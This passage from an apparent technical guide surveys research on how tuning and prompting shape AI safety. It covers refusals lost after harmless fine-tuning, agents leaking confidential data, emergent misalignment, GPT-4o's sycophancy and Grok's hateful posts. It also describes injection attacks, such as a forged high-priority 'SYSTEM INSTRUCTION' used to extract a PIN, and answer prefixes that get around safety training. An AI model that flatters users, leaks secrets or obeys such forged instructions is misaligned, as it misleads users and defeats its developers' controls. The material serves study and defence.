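A stated procedure can also make up for unbalanced examples. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o new ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed distance along the alphabet. Training on examples that favoured certain distances made accuracy uneven across the others. Training on code for the ciphers gave more even accuracy, and combining the code with the examples worked best. If most of the shop's transcripts involve small refunds, adding the refund rule might help the agent with rare large ones.

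### From knowing a rule to following it

These experiments mostly test whether a model gives correct answers, so applying their results to how a model behaves with customers is an extrapolation. The results are least relevant to tone, because every training answer demonstrates the tone the developer wants and the model doesn't have to infer it. Even a few examples can make a base model sound like an assistant.

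Refusals depend more on inference, because the model must apply a general policy to requests it has never seen. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a similar problem using shipping rules in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. The model had to choose a ship for each trade route, either by following a charter with seven rules or by maximising profit. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on worked examples that demonstrated only five of the rules.

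The model followed those five rules almost perfectly, but so did a model trained without the charter documents, because the worked examples were enough to teach them. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. A 27-billion-weight Gemma model did so 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without them. When the researchers replaced documents that showed somebody following these two rules with general descriptions of the rules, the training still helped, but far less.

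Training can also change whether a model follows a rule without changing how well it can describe the rule. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used worked examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 training examples with ones that put profit first, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two models could describe the charter equally well and endorsed it about equally often. A developer who tests a tuned model by asking about its rules could easily miss such a change.

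Putting a rule in the context does not guarantee that a model will follow it either, as the failures in Context2Agent Bench showed. But when a model breaks a rule in its context, the developer can rule out a failure to recall the rule.

Tool use needs both patterns and facts. The format of a command is a pattern that appears in every training example, so tuning should teach it well. Item numbers and refund limits are facts that an agent may need to recall in either direction and that can change at any time. AgentTuning's smaller models gained little on held-out tasks from agent data, which suggests that practice with one set of tools may not carry over to another. The shop would probably do best to train its agent to look up orders and items correctly, and to keep the item list in a database.

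## Loss of refusals after harmless tuning data

Several research groups have found that tuning on harmless data can lower a model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that it declines. For example, if the refund shop trains its agent on a few hundred refund records in which no customer attempts fraud and the agent does nothing wrong, the agent may still become more willing to send a refund to a stolen card when a customer asks.

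### Five models tuned on ordinary agent work

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tuned three open models and two closed ones on records of harmless agent work. One training set covered tasks on websites, and the other covered tasks that agents solve by writing code. They tuned the closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, only on the coding set.

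The researchers measured how well the agents did useful work on 165 tasks from WebArena and on a version of ALFWorld that agents play by writing code. For harmful web tasks, they built WebDojo, a set of seven websites where the agent is told to do things such as buy illegal goods or post abuse. They used 63 of these harmful tasks in the final tests. The 2,085 harmful coding tasks came from an existing benchmark. The table gives percentages before and after tuning.

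| Model and type of work | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

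Every model completed more harmful tasks after tuning, but part of the increase comes from greater skill, because an agent must be able to operate a website to misuse it. On web tasks, refusals rose from two to three for GLM and from two to eight for Qwen, so lost refusals cannot explain why these models completed so many more harmful tasks. Llama's results mix the two causes. Its refusals fell from 20 tasks to 5, while its completed harmful tasks rose from 15 to 39. Gemini showed the clearest loss of refusals, on code tasks.

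The web agents' standard instructions also included "try your best not to reject user's demand", which may be why GLM and Qwen refused so little even before tuning.

The exact figures for the tuned Llama are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. They list its rate of completed harmful web tasks as 61.9%, 76.2% and 63.3%, with refusal rates of 7.9%, 0% and 6.1% respectively. All three completion rates are far above the 23.8% before tuning. The last pair of figures matches counts out of 49 tasks instead of 63, so it probably comes from a smaller test set, but the difference between the first two pairs remains unexplained. The model's success rate on the useful coding tasks is also given as 71.8% in one place and 84.3% in another.

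### A phrase at the start of the answer

Before tuning, all of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot". After tuning, the model put most of the probability at the start of an answer on tokens that begin an action. The first few tokens strongly affect the rest of an answer, as when "Okay" led a base model to write out its reasoning. Hahm and colleagues therefore started every answer with "I can't" and let the tuned Llama continue. With this prefix, the model refused every harmful web task, but its success on useful tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on the web and from 84.3% to 46.8% in code.

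They then searched for a phrase that would make the model refuse only harmful tasks. Their method, Prefix Injection Guard or PING, resembles the prompt search in GEPA. GPT-4o proposes phrases, and a program tries each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks. A phrase's score is

S(a) = (share of harmless tasks the model carries out) + (share of harmful tasks it refuses)

where a is the phrase and the highest possible score is 2. The best phrases go back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. The search for a web agent tested 100 phrases, on seven harmless and seven harmful tasks, though good ones usually appeared within three or four rounds. The phrase it chose for Llama's web agent begins "As an AI committed to ethical standards". A # sign in front makes it a comment in the agent's code, so it does not interfere with the command that follows.

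PING leaves the weights unchanged. The model now generates its output from p_θ(y | c, x, a), so PING is a form of prompting that repairs a side effect of tuning. The table gives the results for code as percentages.

| Model | Refused before tuning | Refused after tuning | Refused with PING | Useful tasks after tuning | Useful tasks with PING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2 | 2.6 | 35.6 | 71.8 | 68.6 |
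| GLM-4-9B | 13.7 | 1.5 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0 | 3.1 | 29.9 | 85.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.1 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.9 | 3.2 | 69.5 | 83.9 | 79.0 |

On average, PING raised refusals by 44.6 percentage points on coding tasks and 68.3 points on web tasks, and lowered success on useful tasks by 1.8 points in both. With PING, all five models refused more harmful coding tasks than they had before tuning, but Llama and Qwen still failed to refuse about two-thirds of them. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that classifies requests, raised Gemini's refusals further, to 80.8%, without reducing its success on useful tasks.

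Developers who run an open model on their own servers can write the first words of its answer and let the model continue, but those who use a closed model through another company's interface can do this only if that company allows it. Hahm and colleagues could not do it with GPT-4o-mini or Gemini, so they put the text after the user's request instead. Control over the start of the answer can also weaken a model's safety, because somebody who downloads an open model can leave out the protective phrase or make the answer begin with agreement, which is a well-known way around safety training.

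For Llama's web agent, text at the start of the answer gave a refusal rate of 79.4%, while the best text that the same search found to place after the user's request gave only 14.3%. Text after the request did work well for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. These models may be better at following such an instruction, though they were also doing a different kind of task.

### Which harmless data weakens refusals

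Hahm and colleagues used only one training set for each type of work. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared five harmless datasets on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions with answers, while GSM8K contains only school maths problems and MedQA only medical exam questions.

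The researchers tuned each model on each dataset three times with LoRA, using a different random seed each time. They also tuned all the weights of two models on the three instruction datasets. This gave 138 tuned versions. Two other language models judged how often each version complied with 288 harmful requests. The table gives the compliance rate in per cent, averaged over the three runs, for the two models tuned both ways.

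| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | Qwen3-8B, LoRA | Qwen3-8B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Alpaca | 46.9 | 79.3 | 25.6 | 47.2 |
| Dolly | 45.2 | 68.9 | 28.3 | 46.5 |
| Code-Alpaca | 38.9 | 78.7 | 28.4 | 62.1 |
| GSM8K | 0.3 | not tested | 3.0 | not tested |
| MedQA | 1.1 | not tested | 2.5 | not tested |

Each LoRA run used only 1,600 training examples. Full tuning weakened refusals more on every dataset, although the two methods also used different learning rates. Across the seven main models, the median rise in compliance after LoRA was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. GSM8K and MedQA usually changed compliance by only a few points, but GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B.

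This difference probably arises because instruction datasets show a model answering every sort of request directly, while maths problems teach a narrower habit. Records of agent work also show a model doing whatever it is asked, so they may be closer to the instruction datasets.

The type of data still does not reliably predict whether a model will keep its refusals. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, report that training on GSM8K weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Cao and colleagues found unaffected. Differences in the amount of training or in the harmful requests could explain the conflict. In Cao and colleagues' runs, changing only the random seed shifted compliance by up to 26 points. A shop that retrains its agent after a policy change would therefore have to test refusals again, even if the new transcripts look much like the old ones.

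### Whether the tuned models still recognise harm

A model that stops refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so Cao and colleagues used a linear probe to test whether the network still represented the distinction internally.

As a model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token. A linear probe turns this list h into a single score:

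s = w · h + b

The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b on the original model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low. They then applied this probe to each tuned version without changing w or b, to test whether the distinction was still where it had been before tuning. A probe refitted to a tuned model might separate the requests even if the distinction were stored in a new form.

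They read the hidden state at the last token of the user's request and again at the end of the fixed markers that signal the start of the model's answer. The model uses the hidden state at this second point to generate the first token of its answer.

At the end of the request, the frozen probe gave a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one at least 99.87% of the time in each of the 138 versions. This was true even of a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

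Just before the answer, the signal had weakened. Cao and colleagues measured how far apart the two groups of scores were by

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread within the groups

In versions whose compliance had risen by at least 10 points, d′ at this later position fell to a median of 38% of its original value, compared with 87% in the other versions. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed in place. With the original model's threshold, the probe now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests just before the answer, but never more than 3% at the end of the request.

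The more a version's compliance had risen, the less of the signal remained, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 versions. Within a single model, the requests it complied with had drifted further than those it refused. In the runs that later lost refusals, the signal had already fallen to about half after 200 examples, while compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

Some change just before the answer is normal, because tuning on any answers changes how the model begins them. A control probe, which detected whether a request was long, also got weaker there. But the harm probe was much more reliable at separating the versions that lost refusals from those that kept them. Its near-perfect scores at the end of the request are somewhat inflated, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from new sources, the probe was weaker even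 in the original models. In the versions that lost refusals, it kept 84% of its d′ on these new requests at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it. Hahm and colleagues found some evidence on this by fitting a similar probe to the tuned Llama agent and adding the probe's direction to the hidden states while the agent was answering. The agent then refused 95.9% of harmful web tasks, up from 6.1%, but it also refused 98% of the harmless ones. The direction clearly affects refusal, but adding it is too crude to serve as a repair.

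Asif and Amiri try to prevent the damage during training instead. Their method leaves the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its hidden states. It first finds the directions in the original model that are related to refusal, then adds a penalty to the training loss:

‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is the hidden state before an edit, h′ is the state after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. Changes in other directions are not penalized, so the model can still learn its new task. In the reported experiments, harmful requests succeeded about as rarely as with the original model, and performance on the new tasks remained competitive. The method requires access to the network's internals, which customers of a closed tuning service do not have.

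### Harmless records of tool use

Agents can do harm without receiving a harmful request. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested whether a model can pick up a tendency to do so from training records in which every action looks innocent. Dixit tuned Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA on sets of about 1,000 records of tool use, most of them written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then ran each trained model 1,000 times through a test scenario in which an agent can leak confidential information.

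| Training records | Attempts with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use data | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records with some hostile actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with the hostile actions removed | 24.6% |

The hostile actions included slowing down or shutting down another agent's program. Removing them made practically no difference. Dixit attributes this to phantom transfer, in which a tendency of the model that wrote the records passes to the model trained on them, without any single step that a filter could catch. Most agent training sets are built by keeping only successful, harmless-looking attempts, and a developer who does this would not notice the transfer.

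The evidence for the general risk is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Dixit could not say whether the tendency lay in the choice of tools, the order of the steps or the wording. The filtered records also differed in their details from those written as harmless from the start, and an agent might learn something from the gaps that filtering leaves. All the leaking results come from one model and one version of the scenario. The records contained no written reasoning, which real agents usually produce between actions. The same models showed no scheming in another set of tests, so the change was narrow.

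Tools can weaken refusals without any tuning. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images and found that the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse was 5.7 percentage points higher on average when they had tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. A chat model's refusals may therefore not carry over when a developer turns it into an agent by prompting alone.

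Further training does not always undo earlier safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety first and then for helpfulness, using direct preference optimization on simulated tool use. The second stage reduced safety only slightly, although earlier work on chat models had led the researchers to expect a large loss. Their test used ordinary requests that carried some risk, so it does not measure resistance to users with bad intentions. But the result suggests that safety training on the same kind of agent work as the later training may last better than safety training on chat.

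### Safety prompts added after tuning

A developer can also limit the loss of refusals by choosing which prompt to use during training. Developers usually train and deploy with the same prompt, since a mismatch might make the model worse at its task. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that a mismatch can help preserve refusals.

Researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, with and without Meta's standard safety prompt, which asks for helpful, respectful and honest answers. They then tested each tuned model on 400 harmful requests, with and without that prompt. GPT-4 graded how harmful the answers were, and the researchers counted only those with the most harmful grade.

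| Safety prompt in tuning | Safety prompt in use | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | No | 2.75% | 20.3% |
| Not tuned | Yes | 0.00% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.4% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.5% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.0% |

Using the safety prompt both during and after tuning gave the worst safety result, worse even than never using it. Adding it only after tuning reduced harmful answers to 1.08% but lowered maths accuracy by 3.5 points. Every tuning example with the safety prompt showed the model simply answering the question, so the model probably learned to treat the prompt as a signal to solve maths problems and associated it less with caution. A prompt that never appeared in the tuning data kept its original effect.

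The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing refusals of harmful requests into the training data nearly eliminated harmful answers to similar requests, but it was not enough for a new set that combined maths problems with harmful requests. Adding the safety prompt after tuning helped with that set too.

The shop should keep its refund limit in the prompt of every training transcript, as advised earlier, but add a general safety prompt only after training. The transcripts show the agent reading the limit and applying it, so training reinforces that behavior. They contain no fraud for the agent to refuse, so training with the safety prompt would only teach the agent that it can ignore that prompt.

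Hahm and colleagues compared PING with other methods, including adding a safety prompt, and PING produced more refusals on all the models they tested. Their safety prompt was in the system prompt, some distance from the answer, and may have little effect on a model tuned to act at once.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses a mismatch in the opposite way. The training prompt asks for the behaviour that the developer does not want, and the developer removes that request before using the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model tuned on these answers learns both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt of every training example and then tested the model without it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

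The training loss may explain this. If the model normally gives a Spanish word at the start of its answer a probability of 0.01, the loss on that word is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and training changes the weights to make Spanish more likely in general. A system prompt that already raises the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.1, which leaves the model little to learn. The prompt doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those. Tan and colleagues saw this pattern in one test when they tracked the probabilities during training, although with GPT-4.1 the Spanish prompt also made the model learn capitals less well.

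Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to programs that pass the tests they are given but fail on other inputs, using training prompts that asked for such programs. Across four settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and learned nearly as much of the useful skill. The prompts that produced the unwanted behaviour most strongly before tuning worked best, so developers can choose a prompt without tuning a model on each candidate.

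The method has attracted attention mainly as a remedy for emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways. In the original 2025 experiment, models tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Hahm and colleagues' agents, by contrast, lost refusals after training on data that showed nothing harmful. But Tan and colleagues also produced mild emergent misalignment by training on answers that only expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

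Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment on the insecure code, the odd tastes and a third dataset. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The effect depended on the prompt's meaning, since a similar prompt that did not mention any fault in the code had no such effect. Anthropic has used the method in training its production models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced emergent misalignment from cheating on tasks by 75% to 90% in that training.

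### Behaviour that returns with a similar prompt

Inoculation may only hide the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could make their inoculated models broadly misaligned again, even though it had not appeared in training and asks for the opposite of the unwanted behaviour.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *Conditional misalignment*. Inoculated models that behaved well on standard questions misbehaved when the system prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers reduced the problem, as did including written reasoning, but neither removed it.

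Diluting bad data with good data had a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when the system prompt asked for answers to the same questions in the format of a piece of Python code. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would have thought it was safe. Training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not remove the misalignment either.

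*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that most strongly bring the behaviour back put the model into hidden states close to those produced by the training prompt. This similarity predicts the effect better than similarity of wording does. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompt used a made-up word, but every tested prompt that contained the word still increased misalignment, and denying that the word applied often did not help.

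Riché and colleagues replace the training prompt with a LoRA correction. They train one correction to produce the unwanted trait, then freeze it and keep it attached while a second correction learns the task, and discard the first before deployment. In their tests, far fewer prompts could bring the trait back after training with the simplest form of this method. It also worked where no prompt could produce the trait, for example because the model refused. But it preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting, and the differences between methods were uncertain across the nine setups.

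Both versions require someone to know which trait to suppress. That is easy with insecure code or Spanish answers, but Dixit's harmless records had no visible fault, so a developer would have had to guess that training on them would make an agent leak secrets.

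## A training update to GPT-4o and a prompt edit to Grok

In April 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. In May, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted about a supposed genocide in South Africa, and in July it praised Hitler. OpenAI traced its failure to training, while xAI blamed the text in Grok's prompt. The incidents allow a rough comparison of tuning and prompting in products with millions of users, although much of the evidence comes from the two companies.

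### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that besides praising users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published a few days earlier.

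OpenAI tuned GPT-4o with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning, which combined reward signals from several sources. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and made other changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A simplified version of the combined reward for an answer y is

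R(y) = (1 − w) · r_main(y) + w · r_thumbs(y)

where w is the weight on users' clicks. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a customer asks ChatGPT to check an angry letter to the refund shop. The main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the clicks score the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. With w at 0.1, the honest answer leads by 0.6. At 0.2 it still leads by 0.2, but at 0.3 the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them. In this example, either of two increases of 0.1 would look safe when tested alone.

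The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because its measures included the same thumbs-up clicks that had probably helped cause it.

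OpenAI watched the new version for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. This is the cleanest comparison of speed in any of the incidents, since one company used both methods on the same fault. The prompt edit was faster even though the old weights were ready to use, and correcting the new weights by further training would have taken longer still. But OpenAI expected the prompt edit only to "mitigate much of the negative impact".

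### The two Grok incidents

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process. The new text was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI restored the old prompt and promised stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its system prompts on GitHub.

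VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* notes that xAI did not say exactly what had changed or who had changed it. A purported copy of the altered prompt circulated, but it came from Grok's answer to a user. It is weak evidence because Grok could have invented it.

PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* traces the July incident to instructions that xAI added to Grok's published prompt over the weekend of 4 July. xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. By the morning of 8 July, users were complaining of a political tilt, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. That day Grok also praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed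 the directive the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused Grok's replies in the evening.

xAI later blamed different text. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back some discarded instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. One told Grok to speak plainly without fear of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

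xAI identified these lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. It concluded that they had made Grok put engagement ahead of its usual values and repeat the attitudes of earlier posts in a thread. Matching a user's tone is harmless in most conversations, but among hateful posts it amounts to an instruction to write another one. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published a new prompt.

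### What outsiders could check

The independent AI researcher Simon Willison did not find the "not afraid to offend" line in the history of xAI's published prompts, so outsiders could not confirm whether or for how long it had been active. Willison had first suspected the instructions that xAI added over the holiday weekend. The timing somewhat supports xAI's account, because those instructions were in place before the worst posts began. On 15 July, xAI also brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, so it evidently did not consider that permission the main cause.

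Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could explain the incident, because small edits to the system prompt do not push other models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, the discarded instructions triggered the behaviour, but weak safety training allowed it. xAI's ablations cannot rule this out, because they varied only the prompt.

Because xAI had published Grok's system prompts, the New York Times could test their effect. It ran past prompts through Grok's developer interface and asked 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A business version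 without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers overall.

If the model behind the interface stayed the same, these differences came from the prompt. But the prompt did not control the answers precisely. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

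Published prompts can also omit changes made elsewhere in a system. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of disinformation. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected tuning or some adjustment to the model's output probabilities, neither of which would have appeared in the prompts on GitHub.

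### Speed, testing and disclosure

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new training. xAI changed Grok's published instructions at least four times between 6 and 15 July 2025. Prompts are easy to edit, which helps with repairs but also made the May incident possible, when a single change before dawn altered Grok's replies across X.

GPT-4o's flattering version was in use for about four days, while xAI's discarded instructions lasted 16 hours. Much of this difference comes from Grok's fault being easier to see. A post praising Hitler is obviously wrong, but a flattering answer may please the person who reads it, and OpenAI spent two days deciding whether it had a problem.

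OpenAI ran many tests on its update, but not the one it needed. At xAI, the May edit bypassed review, and the July update restored old instructions by accident. xAI could have avoided both failures, because prompts are quick to test. It could remove a line and rerun the same posts within minutes, whereas OpenAI would have to retrain the model without a reward signal to test that signal's effect. A week after the release, OpenAI could still say only that each of its changes "may have played a part".

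Outsiders could not read OpenAI's reward weights or the text that xAI blamed. A prompt is at least practical to disclose, and xAI disclosed its prompt edit for a smaller fault in mid-July. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about MechaHitler. xAI added a line telling the model not to trust outside sources about its identity, and Willison (2025) linked to the exact edit. xAI later added "even when asked" to the line, presumably because the first wording was not enough.

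Few companies disclose this much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no disclosed system prompts for the leading models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. xAI's public repository still existed in September 2026 but was last updated on 18 November 2025. xAI edited Grok's prompt often in July 2025, so it probably no longer publishes every change. Even a complete record would not let readers predict a prompt's effects, as GEPA's harmful trivia about honey and dolphins showed.

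### Obedience as instructions multiply

The system prompt of a commercial product may contain dozens of rules. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) measured how many a model can follow together. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. Of 20 models from seven providers, the best included 68% of the words when given all 500. The models also tended to follow instructions near the start of the list more often than later ones.

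That limit has since risen considerably. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in May 2026. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that current models did so well at 500 words that the company had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to miss words at about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 maintained 99% accuracy up to 5,000, except for a dip at 4,000.

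At higher counts, models often failed for reasons other than forgetting. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and output a message saying the request was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output allowance on reasoning. Anthropic's safety filter blocked Claude when harmless words formed a suspicious combination, so Arize removed the risky words and retried. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) likewise excluded 340 of 4,527 prompts for Claude Opus 4.7 because a filter rejected them.

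Including a word is an easy rule to follow, and a score of 99% on 5,000 required words still means about 50 are missing. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a stricter measure, the share of answers that obey every rule. The task was to write a short essay with an exact first word and closing sentence, a fixed number of paragraphs, a word limit and no exclamation marks. The remaining rules required or banned particular words. The table gives the percentage of perfect answers for four of the five models.

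| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Part of this fall occurs because small chances of error compound, as they do in long agent tasks. At 99% per rule, only 45% of answers with 80 independent rules would be perfect. But compliance with each rule also fell. Claude Sonnet 5's results imply that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. This happened even though the average rule was probably getting easier, since the five structural rules made up a smaller share of the longer lists. However, a short essay has limited room for required words, so following one rule can make another harder to follow. By contrast, a shop's rules about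 refunds, deliveries and complaints would seldom all apply to the same message.

Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, this raised the share of rules obeyed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini and 1.8 for a smaller Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. So putting a rule in the system prompt does not automatically make a model more likely to obey it, at least when nobody contradicts the rule. Order may matter too. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) shuffled its rules to separate a rule's position from its difficulty, and found that models obeyed later rules less. The shop should probably put its refund limit near the top.

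### Training a model to rank its instructions

A customer may also contradict the system prompt, for example by telling the refund agent to ignore its limit. The model receives both instructions as text in the same context. Markers show which part came from the developer and which from the user, but the model has to learn what authority each part carries. Developers teach it an instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction to follow when two conflict. The usual order of priority is the system prompt, then the user, then text returned by tools. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising this order in 2024.

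The simplest way to teach the ranking is ordinary supervised tuning on conflicting instructions, with answers that obey the system prompt. For example, the system prompt would set the shop's limit at 100 dollars, a customer claiming to be a manager would demand 140 dollars at once, and the answer would ask the real manager. The training set also needs compatible requests, such as a customer asking for a reply in French, with answers that follow them. Otherwise the model could keep its loss low by ignoring customers.

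Attackers can make their instructions look authoritative, so the training examples have to include such imitations. In one attack from *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for hierarchy, the system prompt contains a secret four-digit PIN. The attacker presents a numbered priority scale, labels their own commands "SYSTEM INSTRUCTION (PRIORITY: 1000)" and demands a summary that includes the PIN. A program can check whether the PIN appears in the answer, which makes this kind of conflict well suited to reinforcement learning. Another method, listed in *IH-Benchmark*, adds a signal to each input token to show its type of source. An attacker who controls only the text cannot forge that signal.

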